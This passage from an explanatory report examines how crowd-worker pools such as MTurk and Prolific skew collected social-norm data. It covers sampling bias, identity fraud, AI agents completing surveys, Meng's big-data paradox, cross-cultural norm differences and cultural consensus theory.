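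Frequent workers also become practised at taking part in studies. Pew Research Center cites a 2014 study in which the median worker reported taking part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the past week. Stewart and colleagues found that 36% of their workers had done tasks for more than one of the seven laboratories. Separate research projects may therefore have used many of the same people, so agreement between two norm datasets from MTurk is weaker confirmation than it appears.

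### Filters, timing and the choice of task

Requesters can restrict a task to workers in certain countries, or to workers whose past work other requesters have approved. In the week that Pew Research Center studied, academics limited 39% of the groups of tasks they posted to workers in the United States, while businesses limited 16% of theirs. Such filters don't always shrink the pool much. When Stewart and colleagues limited their analysis to American workers and tasks that required an approval rate above 80%, the number of workers their laboratories could reach together fell only from 11,800 to 10,900.

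An approval filter can still change who answers. Workers earn approval by giving requesters what they want, so requiring a high score may favour people who have learned to guess the expected answer. That skill is useful for finding cats in photographs, but less useful when a researcher wants workers' own opinions of a cousin who arrives late to a wedding.

If a task has no country filter, the time of day also affects which countries its workers come from. In Difallah and colleagues' survey, Americans made up about 45% of workers at 10:00 UTC, when it is early morning in New York and afternoon in India. They made up about 90% at midnight UTC, which is evening in New York. Someone who posted a task about table manners in the morning and a follow-up in the evening could find a large difference of opinion only because the workers came from different countries. A filter for the United States would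 prevent this, but the hour would presumably still affect how many respondents had daytime jobs.

Speed has a similar effect. Boas and colleagues got 500 completed surveys from American MTurk workers within 15 minutes. A task that fills up so fast can include only people who were looking for work at that moment. Stewart and colleagues found that small batches drew on a pool of about 3,400 workers and the largest on about 11,400. Higher pay did not enlarge the pool. The best-paid quarter of their tasks reached about 6,200 workers, and the worst-paid quarter about 8,400. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the most active workers look out for good tasks and take them before others can. Requesters have good reasons to pay fairly, but doing so is unlikely to bring in a wider public.

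Software sometimes selects who takes a survey. Boas and colleagues let Facebook show their advertisement to whichever users would complete the survey at the lowest cost, and 90% of the American respondents were 55 or older. Langer describes the "routers" that some panel companies use to distribute people among surveys. A router might screen for beer drinkers and send them all to a survey about beer. The next survey in line then contains no beer drinkers, even if it is about buying rounds in a pub, and the researcher who commissioned it has no way of knowing.

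A pool can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to researchers. In July 2021, a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn money went viral, and large numbers of young women signed up. Researchers who had set no limits on gender or age found their samples full of women in their twenties. In a norm study that ran from June to August, this shift in the sample could have been mistaken for a change in the public's manners.

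A sudden influx of workers can make samples more representative. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite a finding that workers who joined MTurk in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, made samples less attentive but also more diverse and closer to the American population. Difallah and colleagues saw the American share of MTurk workers drop sharply around May 2016, probably because Amazon had relaxed its limits on foreign workers.

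### Nine opt-in sources compared

MTurk is one of many places to find paid respondents. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 13,053 people in nine samples. The sources included Prolific, Connect (CloudResearch's platform), the survey marketplace Lucid, the panel Forthright, and MTurk without filters. From Prolific and Connect, they collected one sample with demographic quotas and one without. A quota limits how many people from each group can take part, to bring the sample's makeup closer to the population's.

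The researchers measured how well each sample represented the public by comparing it with the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES) survey. They added up the absolute differences between the two on each trait and attitude, so a perfect match would score zero. They also measured what they call response validity, which covers attention, effort, honesty, speeding through the questions and dropping out.

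The sources that best matched the public often didn't have the most careful respondents. Lucid and Forthright came closest to the ANES, on both the traits their quotas controlled and their respondents' attitudes. But Lucid was in the lowest group for response validity, and Forthright was in the middle group. Prolific and Connect were in the highest group but matched the public less well. Unfiltered MTurk did badly on nearly everything.

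Phone use may explain part of this. About 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used a mobile device, compared with less than 10% on the other sources. People who take surveys on a phone may be more like the general public than people who spend hours doing surveys at a computer, but they are also more likely to be distracted.

Anyone collecting norms faces a trade-off between careful workers and typical ones. Judging whether an action is acceptable takes one tap on a phone, so a broad and slightly careless sample could do it reasonably well. Writing a rule of thumb that satisfies several pages of guidelines is much harder, so a requester will be tempted to use the most diligent workers available. The written norms would then come from less typical people than the judgements do.

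Stagnaro and colleagues put two attention checks at the start of the survey, questions that anyone who reads the instructions will answer correctly. Removing people who failed them raised average validity from 0.771 to 0.822, with the biggest gains in the worst samples, and did little harm to representativeness. Much stricter filtering was riskier, especially on Lucid.

Adding people from an underrepresented group may not make a sample representative. In all nine samples, the Republicans differed more from Republicans in the ANES than the Democrats did from Democrats in the ANES. A sample could therefore have the right number of Republicans and still represent them poorly.

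### The decline of Mechanical Turk

MTurk workers no longer have a reputation for being attentive, but in 2015 they were the most attentive respondents Boas and colleagues recruited. Among the American respondents, 93% of those from MTurk passed a question designed to catch people who hadn't read the instructions, compared with 66% of those from Facebook and 40% of those from Qualtrics.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the two answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated in samples of 100 people each from Prolific and Connect. In a sample of 400 from MTurk, more than 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning that people who agreed with one statement also tended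 to agree with its opposite.

Random clicking would produce no correlation, but a positive one can appear when people choose the same answer all the way down the page. Nearly half of the MTurk respondents answered in this contradictory way. Kay then surveyed 600 workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, but the result was much the same. Discarding people who failed common attention checks didn't solve the problem either.

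Contradictory answers would seriously damage a norm dataset. A worker who agrees with everything will agree both that using a phone at dinner is rude and that it is fine. If the task shows only the first statement, the answer looks like an ordinary opinion.

Kay's workers also reported a very different gender balance from earlier ones. In the two MTurk samples from 2024, 77% and 81% said they were men. In Difallah and colleagues' survey, 55% of American workers were women. The workforce may have changed that much in seven years, but some respondents may also have given false information about themselves. Kay cites a finding by Stagnaro and colleagues that about 40% of MTurk participants admitted to lying in surveys on the platform.

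Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* that MTurk announced it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026. New norm collections will increasingly have to use other platforms, but many systems still learn from datasets that MTurk workers produced.

### False identities and answers written by AI

Every comparison between workers and the public assumes respondents are who they claim to be. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found people buying and selling MTurk worker identities on Facebook. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and were trying to earn money from surveys that weren't meant for them.

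Commercial panels have had similar trouble. Langer reports that American prosecutors charged eight people over a scheme from 2014 to 2024 in which a survey company allegedly paid people it called "ants" to pose as genuine respondents. YouGov, the source of the polls on phones at dinner, apologised for flawed data in a British study that had seemed to show young adults returning to church. Some of its anti-fraud measures had not been working properly, and fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result by a few points.

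AI has made it easier for workers to submit answers that aren't their own. They can ask a chatbot for a single answer or have an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, complete the whole task. To estimate how common such agents are, Zhang and colleagues put 12 detection tests into a survey and tried them first on 211 people who took it in person, then on several AI agents. Many of the tests were useless because agents passed them or humans failed them. Five worked well, including one that checked for unnatural typing and one with instructions that only a machine would notice.

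Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of these five tests. On Prolific, 6% of respondents did, but with a sample of 200, that is not clearly different from the in-person rate. The failure rates were 10.8% on Connect, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on the Qualtrics panel and 41% among 100 respondents from MTurk. If honest online respondents fail as often as the people tested in person, about 4% of the Prolific respondents and about 40% of those on MTurk were AI agents. The true figures could be lower, because people at home may fail a test by looking up an answer or pasting in text, without using an agent.

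Other studies have found less use of AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test. The flagged answers were poor, whereas real chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure, so the study's lead author thinks most of the flagged answers came from older, scripted bots. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also consider the warnings about AI overstated, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. In these studies, MTurk is much worse than the rest, but it is still quite unclear whether the problem elsewhere is small or negligible.

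Zhang and colleagues' survey included a question about a norm, asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Responses that failed the tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the others. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people who answered in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the flagged responses had inflated the apparent acceptance of AI. Some of that acceptance may be sincere, since people who use an agent to do their surveys presumably don't think it very wrong. Still, a researcher who hadn't run the tests would have reported a much more permissive norm.

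These tests may miss people who do the task themselves but use a chatbot to write or polish their text. This could be the bigger problem when collecting typical stories and rules of thumb. Workers who give a chatbot the same prompt will probably get similar replies, so a collection can have many contributors and little variety. A method that counts repeated events, such as Li and colleagues' system for building scripts, would count ten workers' stories from one chatbot as independent evidence of agreement. The stories would also omit rare customs that the workers might have remembered.

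AI and false identities both weaken the connection between a recorded trait and an opinion. When a 70-year-old woman rates phone use at dinner, her answer is some evidence of what women her age think. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI agent can answer questions about shampoo fluently without ever having used any. It can also rate phone use at dinner without ever having eaten dinner. The dataset may still list the answer under "female, 70" because the account's owner or the agent entered those details.

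In YouGov's figures, 6% of people aged 65 and over accept phones at family dinner, compared with 31% of those under 30. If 30% of the respondents listed as 65 or over were really under 30, acceptance in that group would appear to be 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 31%, or 13.5%, more than double the true figure. The generations would then seem to disagree less than they do, even if the sample had the right number of people listed as older.

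Stagnaro and colleagues found that some familiar patterns, such as greater support for Donald Trump among men, appeared only in their more representative samples, which suggests that people in the other samples may have misreported who they were. Langer cites an opt-in survey of Orthodox Christians that may show the same problem. More than a quarter of the people who identified as Macedonian Orthodox were also listed as Black or Hispanic, and the institute that ran the survey did not believe the results.

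Platforms have responded with identity documents, checks on internet addresses and devices, and software that looks for signs of AI. Langer's firm has asked providers for evidence of how well their controls work but has not yet received it. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with the fewest failures had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent anyone from running many agents at once. Cost also offers some protection, though this will weaken if agents become cheaper. One expert who knew all of the team's tests built an agent that went undetected, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

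*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (Anders, Buder and colleagues, 2026) calls for researchers, platforms and institutions to combine several kinds of defence and keep updating them. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) argues that the threat from AI is greater when respondents can volunteer than when researchers choose them in advance, and that interviewing people face to face almost removes it. Identity checks cannot establish who thought of an answer. Even if a platform confirms that an account belongs to a 70-year-old woman, she can still paste in a chatbot's answer to a question about using phones at dinner.

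## When a skewed pool changes the reported norm

A skewed pool of workers distorts the reported norm only when the over-represented people judge differently from the rest of the public. MTurk workers were younger than other Americans, for instance, but that makes no difference to a question on which young and old people agree.

### The size of the bias

When a population consists of two groups, the bias in a reported figure is:

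bias = (sample share − population share) × (difference between the groups' answers)

Both shares belong to the same group, and the difference is that group's answer minus the other group's.

In an invented example, under-40s make up 40% of the public but 70% of a pool of workers. Making phone calls at the table is acceptable to 60% of under-40s but only 30% of older people. Acceptance is therefore 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30%, or 42%, among the public and 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%, among the workers. The bias is the extra share of under-40s in the pool (0.3) times the gap in acceptance between the age groups (30 points), or 9 points. It turns a minority into a narrow majority, so a dataset that stores the majority's answer would label phone calls at the table as acceptable.

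The formula multiplies two gaps, so the bias is small if either gap is small. If 97% of under-40s and 95% of older people object to queue-jumping, the same pool overstates the share who object by only 0.6 percentage points.

Whether the majority flips also depends on how close the public is to an even split. Suppose 90% of under-40s and 60% of older people accepted phoning at the table. The workers' figure would be 81% and the public's 72%, again a gap of 9 points, but the label would stay the same because both figures are above half. If the public were split 49 to 51, a bias of two points would be enough to reverse the majority.

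With more than two groups, the bias is the sum, across groups, of each group's excess share times its answer. In YouGov's poll on looking at a phone during family dinner, 19% of all adults found it acceptable, including 31% of those under 30 and 6% of those aged 65 and over. A pool with 20 points too many people under 30 and 20 points too few aged 65 and over would report 24% instead of 19%. The estimate of how many Americans accept it would be about a quarter too high, but the majority label would still be right.

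These calculations assume that workers under 40 answer like other people under 40. That may be false. Stagnaro and colleagues found that Republicans in their opt-in samples differed from Republicans in a national survey. If workers in both age groups were five points more tolerant of phones than other people their age, the pool in the invented example would report 56%, and matching the pool's ages to the public's would still leave an error of five points.

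### Why more workers do not help

A more general formula covers both kinds of error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that for any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between whether a person answered (1 if they did, 0 if they didn't) and their opinion. The second term depends on *f*, the fraction of the population that answered. It is zero if everyone answered and grows as more people are missing. The third term, σ, is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no question it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share saying yes, so it is largest when the public is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees.

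The equation is exact however people came to be in the sample, as long as they report their opinions accurately.

Suppose the public in the phone example is 250 million adults, and 1,000 workers answer. The second term is then about 500, and σ is √(0.42 × 0.58), or about 0.49. Because the correlation is multiplied by about 500, a value below 0.0004 is enough to produce an error of 9 points. Most researchers would dismiss a correlation that small.

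Now suppose the researcher hires 100,000 workers from the same platform. If 70% of them are again under 40, they will still report 51%. The second term falls from 500 to 50, but ρ becomes ten times larger, because the additional answers also come disproportionately from people who tolerate phones.

More answers reduce random error, but here they also make the researcher more certain of a majority that doesn't exist. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 100 workers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 61%, which includes the true figure of 42%. With 1,000 workers it runs from 48% to 54%, and with 10,000 from 50% to 52%, so both intervals exclude the true figure.

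In the phone example, the workers' answers are about as accurate as those of 30 people picked at random, however many workers answer. A random sample of that size would also typically miss the true figure by about 9 points.

Using a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's voters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400.

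Random selection avoids the problem because it leaves only a chance correlation between answering and opinion. That correlation is typically about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the size of the population, so it shrinks as the population grows and cancels the growth of the second term. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

A non-random sample can also be accurate if it includes nearly everyone. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a sample of 99% of the population has almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased. Big samples are not safe in general, however. If ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and the answer a person would give, is 0.05, even a sample of half the population is worth no more than 400 random answers. A platform with a hundred thousand workers includes only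 a tiny fraction of the American public, so its size does not make it accurate.

Researchers can't calculate ρ from the sample, since everyone in it answered. Meng could calculate it because the election results later showed how people had voted, but there is no such count of the public's opinions on table manners. The correlation also changes with the question. The same workers might be an excellent sample for norms about queuing and a poor one for norms about phones, so researchers also need to look at how much people's judgements of ordinary conduct differ.

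### Differences within the United States

Forbes and colleagues tested for such differences among the people who worked on Social Chemistry 101. They had 50 workers analyse each of 400 rules of thumb, then ran regressions to see which worker traits predicted their answers to the same rule or action. The table gives the coefficients, with a dash for results that were not statistically significant.

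| Trait | Expected agreement with the rule | Expected agreement with the judgement of the action | Cultural pressure | How good or bad the action is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| Living in a more urban area | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| More education | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
| Living in a more Democratic state | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| Larger household | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
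| Higher income | −0.027 | – | – | – |
| Higher social class | – | – | – | – |
| Greater age | – | – | – | – |

These effects are small. Each coefficient is the change in the answer when the trait increases by one standard deviation. Men and women are about two standard deviations apart on a yes-or-no measure of gender, so the largest coefficient implies a gap of about 0.2 steps on the five-step agreement scale. A full step is the difference between expecting about half of people to agree and expecting 75% to 90% to agree. By the bias formula, a pool whose share of women is 20 percentage points too high would raise the average answer by 0.04 steps.

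The coefficients don't show that Americans of all kinds judge everyday conduct alike. Most of the significant ones concern how much agreement workers expected, not the workers' own views. For the last column, Forbes and colleagues had asked for the rule writer's judgement rather than the workers' approval.

All 50 workers also came from the same vetted pool of 137, and their shared training probably made their answers more alike. The lack of an age effect is weak evidence because only about twenty people in the pool were outside the 21–49 range. Forbes and colleagues measured politics crudely, using the voting record of each worker's state, so a conservative in California counted as leaning Democratic. Comparisons within the pool also can't show how its members differ from people who would never have joined it.

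The differences are somewhat larger in a broader group of workers. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited Americans on Prolific in samples that matched the population on sex, age and race. In one task, 506 people imagined receiving emails from a colleague and rated how polite they were, from 1 to 5. Every older age group rated the same emails 0.08 to 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25 did. People with degrees rated them about 0.14 points lower than people with only a high-school education, and women rated them 0.04 points lower than men. Black participants rated them 0.13 points higher than white participants did.

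Different traits mattered when another 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. Education had no significant effect, and men and women did not differ significantly. Black participants rated the comments 0.29 points more offensive than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest group did. Correcting a pool for education would therefore improve the politeness ratings slightly but do little for the offensiveness ratings.

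Even these gaps usually bias an average only slightly. In Pew Research Center's survey, the share of college graduates was 15 percentage points higher among American MTurk workers than among employed adults. If the politeness results hold for those groups, the extra graduates lower the average rating by 0.15 × 0.14, or about 0.02 points on a five-point scale.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with the scores earlier workers had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white participants' ratings but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants', so they suggest that the original workers were mostly white. Part of the gap may instead come from having so few ratings per comment. Each comment received fewer than nine on average, and in a sample that mirrors the country, only about one would come from a Black participant. An average of one or two ratings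 is noisy, so it would correlate less well with almost any other scores.

Norms also vary with where people live. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?*, a review of geographical differences in psychology, describes an index of how strong norms are, and how little deviance people tolerate, in each US state. Mississippi and Alabama were among the strictest states, and California and Oregon among the most relaxed. But no state's share of Boas and colleagues' MTurk sample was off by more than about three points. Even if one state's residents differed from other Americans by 30 points on some norm, a three-point error in that state's share would shift the national figure by less than one point. The errors could add up if a pool had too few people from many strict states.

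### Differences between countries

The gap in shares is much larger when researchers use workers from one country to describe the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population but 100% of an all-American pool. With a gap of 96 points, the reported norm is off by nearly the whole difference between Americans and everyone else.

Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, measured how large such differences are. Between 2000 and 2003, they asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as eating, singing or arguing, were in 15 situations, such as a library, a funeral or a bus. They also asked whether participants agreed with statements such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms", and used the answers to score each nation for tightness, meaning strong norms and little tolerance for breaking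 them. Scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1 and India at 11.0. In tighter nations, people generally considered fewer behaviours appropriate in everyday situations.

Differences between nations accounted for about 31% of the variation in how restrictive people's ratings were, averaged over all the situations, a large share for a single trait. Most MTurk workers were American and many of the rest were Indian, so a task open to all of them would have mixed people from a fairly loose nation with people from a very tight one.

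A larger and more recent survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), gives a different impression. Eriksson and colleagues collected ratings of 15 behaviours in 10 situations from 25,422 people in 90 societies, reusing most of the earlier list and adding resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. They found that norms vary "far more across situations than across societies". For example, people nearly everywhere think that talking in a park is more appropriate than kissing in a job interview.

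The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Gelfand and colleagues' 31% comes from averaging each person's ratings over all situations, which removes the differences between situations, such as a library and a party, and leaves only how strict the person is overall. Eriksson and colleagues kept the differences between situations, which are so large that the differences between societies look small beside them. Workers from one country can therefore rank behaviours in roughly the same order as people elsewhere but draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in a different place.

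Eriksson and colleagues also found that societies were more permissive when their people gave protecting individuals, for example from pain, priority over loyalty, authority and purity. Scores for this priority ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. A one-point increase went with ratings that were 0.28 points more permissive on a six-point scale, so the predicted gap between the two countries is about 0.9 points. That could move a borderline behaviour from slightly inappropriate to slightly appropriate, but it would not make a clearly inappropriate one, such as kissing in a job interview, acceptable.

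Societies with a more individualistic morality were especially tolerant of behaviour that people consider vulgar, but less tolerant of behaviour they consider inconsiderate. Relative to its overall strictness, a pool drawn from such societies would therefore be too lenient about vulgar behaviour and too strict about inconsiderate behaviour. Subtracting a constant from its ratings wouldn't correct this.

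Norms changed little in the 20 years between the two surveys. Across the 22 societies compared, average acceptance rose most for crying (0.56 points) and listening to music on headphones (0.48 points), and fell most for flirting (0.34 points). The ranking of situations by restrictiveness seems even more stable. Gelfand and colleagues found that their American ratings of how restrictive each situation is correlated at 0.92 with those from a study published in 1974.

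Both surveys have sampling problems of their own. About half of the 2011 participants were students, and the 199 Americans all came from Washington, Maryland and Virginia. Eriksson and colleagues' participants had an average age of 27, and more than half were students. Eriksson and colleagues compared their participants' moral values and religious belief with those in representative surveys of the same societies, and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.81. This is reassuring about how the societies rank, but it doesn't rule out a similar error in all of them, which could arise if young people everywhere are more relaxed about swearing.

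Nationality also leaves much of the disagreement between people unexplained. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people from 21 countries rate how offensive social media comments were. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions. Yet country accounted for only 2.9% of the variance in ratings and region for 0.7%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. All participants had to be fluent in English, which may have made the countries look more alike than they are.

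Part of the individual variation came from moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher offensiveness ratings. If such people are either more likely or less likely than others to do crowd work, participation will correlate with opinion in a way that a table of ages and nationalities wouldn't reveal.

Differences between countries are much clearer when workers describe customs instead of rating behaviour. Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, asked people in the United States and India, mostly MTurk workers, about typical weddings, funerals and four other rituals. The Americans described weddings lasting a few hours with fewer than 100 guests, while the Indians described weddings lasting several days with several hundred. American funerals took a few hours, while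 Indian funeral rites took 13 days and involved about twice as many people.

The two groups also disagreed about who is important at weddings and funerals. Americans named the bride's mother as the most important person at a wedding after the couple, while Indians named the groom's mother. For funerals, Americans ranked the pastor or priest highly, but Indians listed only family. Indian participants also mentioned that the bride may not yet know her in-laws, or even her future husband, which few Americans would think to include in a story about a typical wedding.

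When answers differ this much, even a slight skew in the pool can badly distort an average. Suppose a dataset is meant to describe American funerals, which last about three hours, but 5% of the workers describe 13-day Indian rites. The average would be over 18 hours, which is wrong for both countries. The median would still be three hours, so Acharya and colleagues were right to use medians.

The researchers had only 77 responses, with as few as five for each ritual in each country, so they treat the results as qualitative. The Indian answers may also describe one part of India better than the rest. Seventeen participants gave Tamil as their native language and only seven gave Hindi, although Hindi has far more speakers in India. This fits Boas and colleagues' finding that nearly half of their Indian MTurk respondents lived in Tamil Nadu. The contrast between funerals of a few hours and funerals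 of 13 days is too big to be an accident of sampling, but five people's answers can't establish how long funerals last in a country as varied as India.

### Which norms hold up

Norms that almost everyone in a country shares are the safest to collect from a skewed pool. Workers of any age will report that people should join the back of a queue. They will also agree when they compare very different situations, for example that singing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. For American norms of this kind, a few hundred attentive workers are probably as good a source as a national random sample.

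Contested norms are much less safe to collect from crowd workers, particularly if opinion depends on something that also affects who does crowd work. Age and religion are obvious candidates, since MTurk had too few older people and too few who reported a religion. Such a pool may give a reasonable average for the politeness of office emails but a misleading one for working on a day of rest or using a phone in front of one's grandparents. A skewed pool is more likely to distort exact percentages than to change which view has the majority, except where the public is almost evenly split.

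Customs are the least reliable kind of norm to collect from workers outside the community that practices them. For NormBank, an American worker described Cambodian New Year, though the people who celebrate it had almost no chance of being in the worker pool.

Researchers can check part of this by comparing the answers of different groups within their pool. If workers under and over 40 agree on a norm, having too many young workers probably hasn't distorted it. But the check needs enough people in each group. A pool like that of Social Chemistry 101 has only about twenty people outside the 21–49 age range. Their answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ from everyone else's by about 24 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, so a real difference of 20 points would go unnoticed more often than not.

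## Asking workers what other people think

Opinion polls treat people as respondents, who speak only for themselves, while anthropologists more often treat them as informants, who describe the customs of their community. An informant doesn't have to be typical. A vegetarian can explain that guests should try what their host has cooked, and a man who checks his phone throughout dinner may know that others find it rude. If crowd workers are informants, it matters much less that they are younger or less religious than the public, as long as they know the norms other people share.

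People usually learn the manners of an unfamiliar place by asking locals what people there do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* compares a robot that asks people about their norms to a visitor abroad who questions the locals. The visitor doesn't need a random sample, because a few locals can explain how the queue at the bakery works. If they all give the same explanation without consulting each other, it is probably right. Li and colleagues' suggestion that about 40 stories may be enough for a script is most plausible if the writers are informants.

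### Recovering the answers from agreement

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model, which anthropologists call cultural consensus theory. Its central idea is that knowledgeable people agree because they know the same answers, while people who guess agree only by chance. One of the paper's examples is a study by the anthropologist Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when he tested them again.

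The model assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the culture. "Correct" means what the community holds, so "phones at dinner are rude" can be a correct answer. The researcher doesn't know these answers. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares finding them to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of people who know the subject.

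Each informant has a competence, *D*, which is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they choose at random among the *L* possible answers, so:

chance of a correct answer = *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*

An informant with a competence of 0.7 will get 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 85%, of yes-or-no questions right.

Without the key, the researcher can't count anyone's correct answers, but can count how often two informants agree. If both know the answer, they are certain to agree, and the probability of this is *D*₁*D*₂. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability 1/*L*. This gives:

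chance of agreement = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*

For yes-or-no questions, *D*₁*D*₂ is therefore twice the rate of agreement minus 1. Working out each informant's competence separately takes at least three informants. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 86% of the questions, Ann and Carla on 81.5%, and Ben and Carla on 78%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is 0.8 and Carla's is 0.7. With more informants there are more pairs than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit best.

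Finally, the model works out the answer key, giving more weight to more competent informants. If two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.2 both answer "true", the probability that the answer is true is 93%. If they disagree, the more competent one has an 86% chance of being right.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. They estimated each student's competence only from how much the students' answers agreed, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with actual scores. The method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers, and 37 when it used only four students, two of them poor informants.

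They also calculated how many informants a researcher needs, assuming yes-or-no questions and equally competent informants. According to their table, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of the questions with 99% confidence. Each informant is right 85% of the time, so each one who gives an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each one who gives the other answer divides them by the same factor. When six informants agree and three don't, the three dissenting votes cancel three of the six, and the remaining three give odds of 5.7³, or about 180 to 1, which is a confidence of more than 99%. At least six of the nine will give the correct answer on about 97% of questions. Most of the rest are five-to-four splits, which the researcher would leave undecided.

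The required number rises to 14 if average competence is 0.6 and to 23 if it is 0.5, still far fewer people than an opinion poll needs. A poll needs more because it has to measure how opinion is divided, while the consensus model only has to identify a single answer that most informants already know. By this standard, the 137 workers behind Social Chemistry 101 would be more than enough for any question on which their culture has one answer.

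### When there is more than one answer key

The calculation assumes that all the informants share one answer key, that they answer independently, and that each is equally competent on every question. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the method still works when the questions differ fairly widely in difficulty. The first two assumptions are more of a problem for crowd work.

Researchers check for a single answer key with factor analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of correlations. If all informants share a key, their competence should explain most of their agreement. The pattern competence produces should be several times as strong as the next one, and no informant should score below zero on it.

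Data from a town in Guatemala illustrate the check. When 24 informants sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the main pattern in their answers accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%, and their average competence was 0.82. The informants also said which diseases need "cold" remedies and which need "hot" ones, a traditional distinction. For remedies, the two strongest patterns were almost equal, at 23% and 20%, and 11 informants had negative competence scores. All 24 agreed that measles is contagious, but they split 13 to 10 on whether it needs a cold remedy. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, so there was no answer key to recover.

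The check is less reliable when a small group has a different answer key. Suppose researchers ask a large pool of workers about visiting other people's homes. For 80% of the workers, guests keep their shoes on, and for the other 20%, guests take them off. The two groups' answer keys differ on one question in five, including this one. Every worker has a competence of 0.7 in their own group's customs.

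If the researchers fit a single answer key to these answers, the majority's competence is estimated at about 0.69 and the minority's at about 0.49. The minority seem ignorant because they know different customs. Each of their answers then counts only about 60% as much as a majority worker's, which further reduces the influence of a group that is already outnumbered. The check would not reveal the mistake, because nobody's score is negative and the main pattern is more than seven times as strong as the next. That ratio was about five in the students' general-knowledge test, which Romney and colleagues considered a good fit.

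The method would report with near certainty that guests keep their shoes on. If 80% of the pool came from shoes-off homes instead, it would report the opposite with the same certainty, whatever the public does. The makeup of the pool therefore matters again when there are two answer keys. If every worker comes from the same group, no check on their answers can reveal that another key exists.

Answers that aren't independent cause a different error. If some workers pasted in answers from the same chatbot, the model would rate them as the most competent informants in the pool, because they would agree with one another almost perfectly. Widespread mistakes cause a similar error. The one question the method got wrong in the students' test was whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most of the students believed he was, so the method treated that as the correct answer.

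The model is also meant for shared knowledge, and Romney and colleagues warn against using it for personal preferences, which have no correct answer. A worker's own feeling about phones at dinner is a preference, but whether most Americans mind them is a fact, with the same answer for workers of every age. Questions about other people can therefore have one correct answer even when workers' own opinions differ, but the results depend on how well workers know that answer.

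### Estimates of agreement

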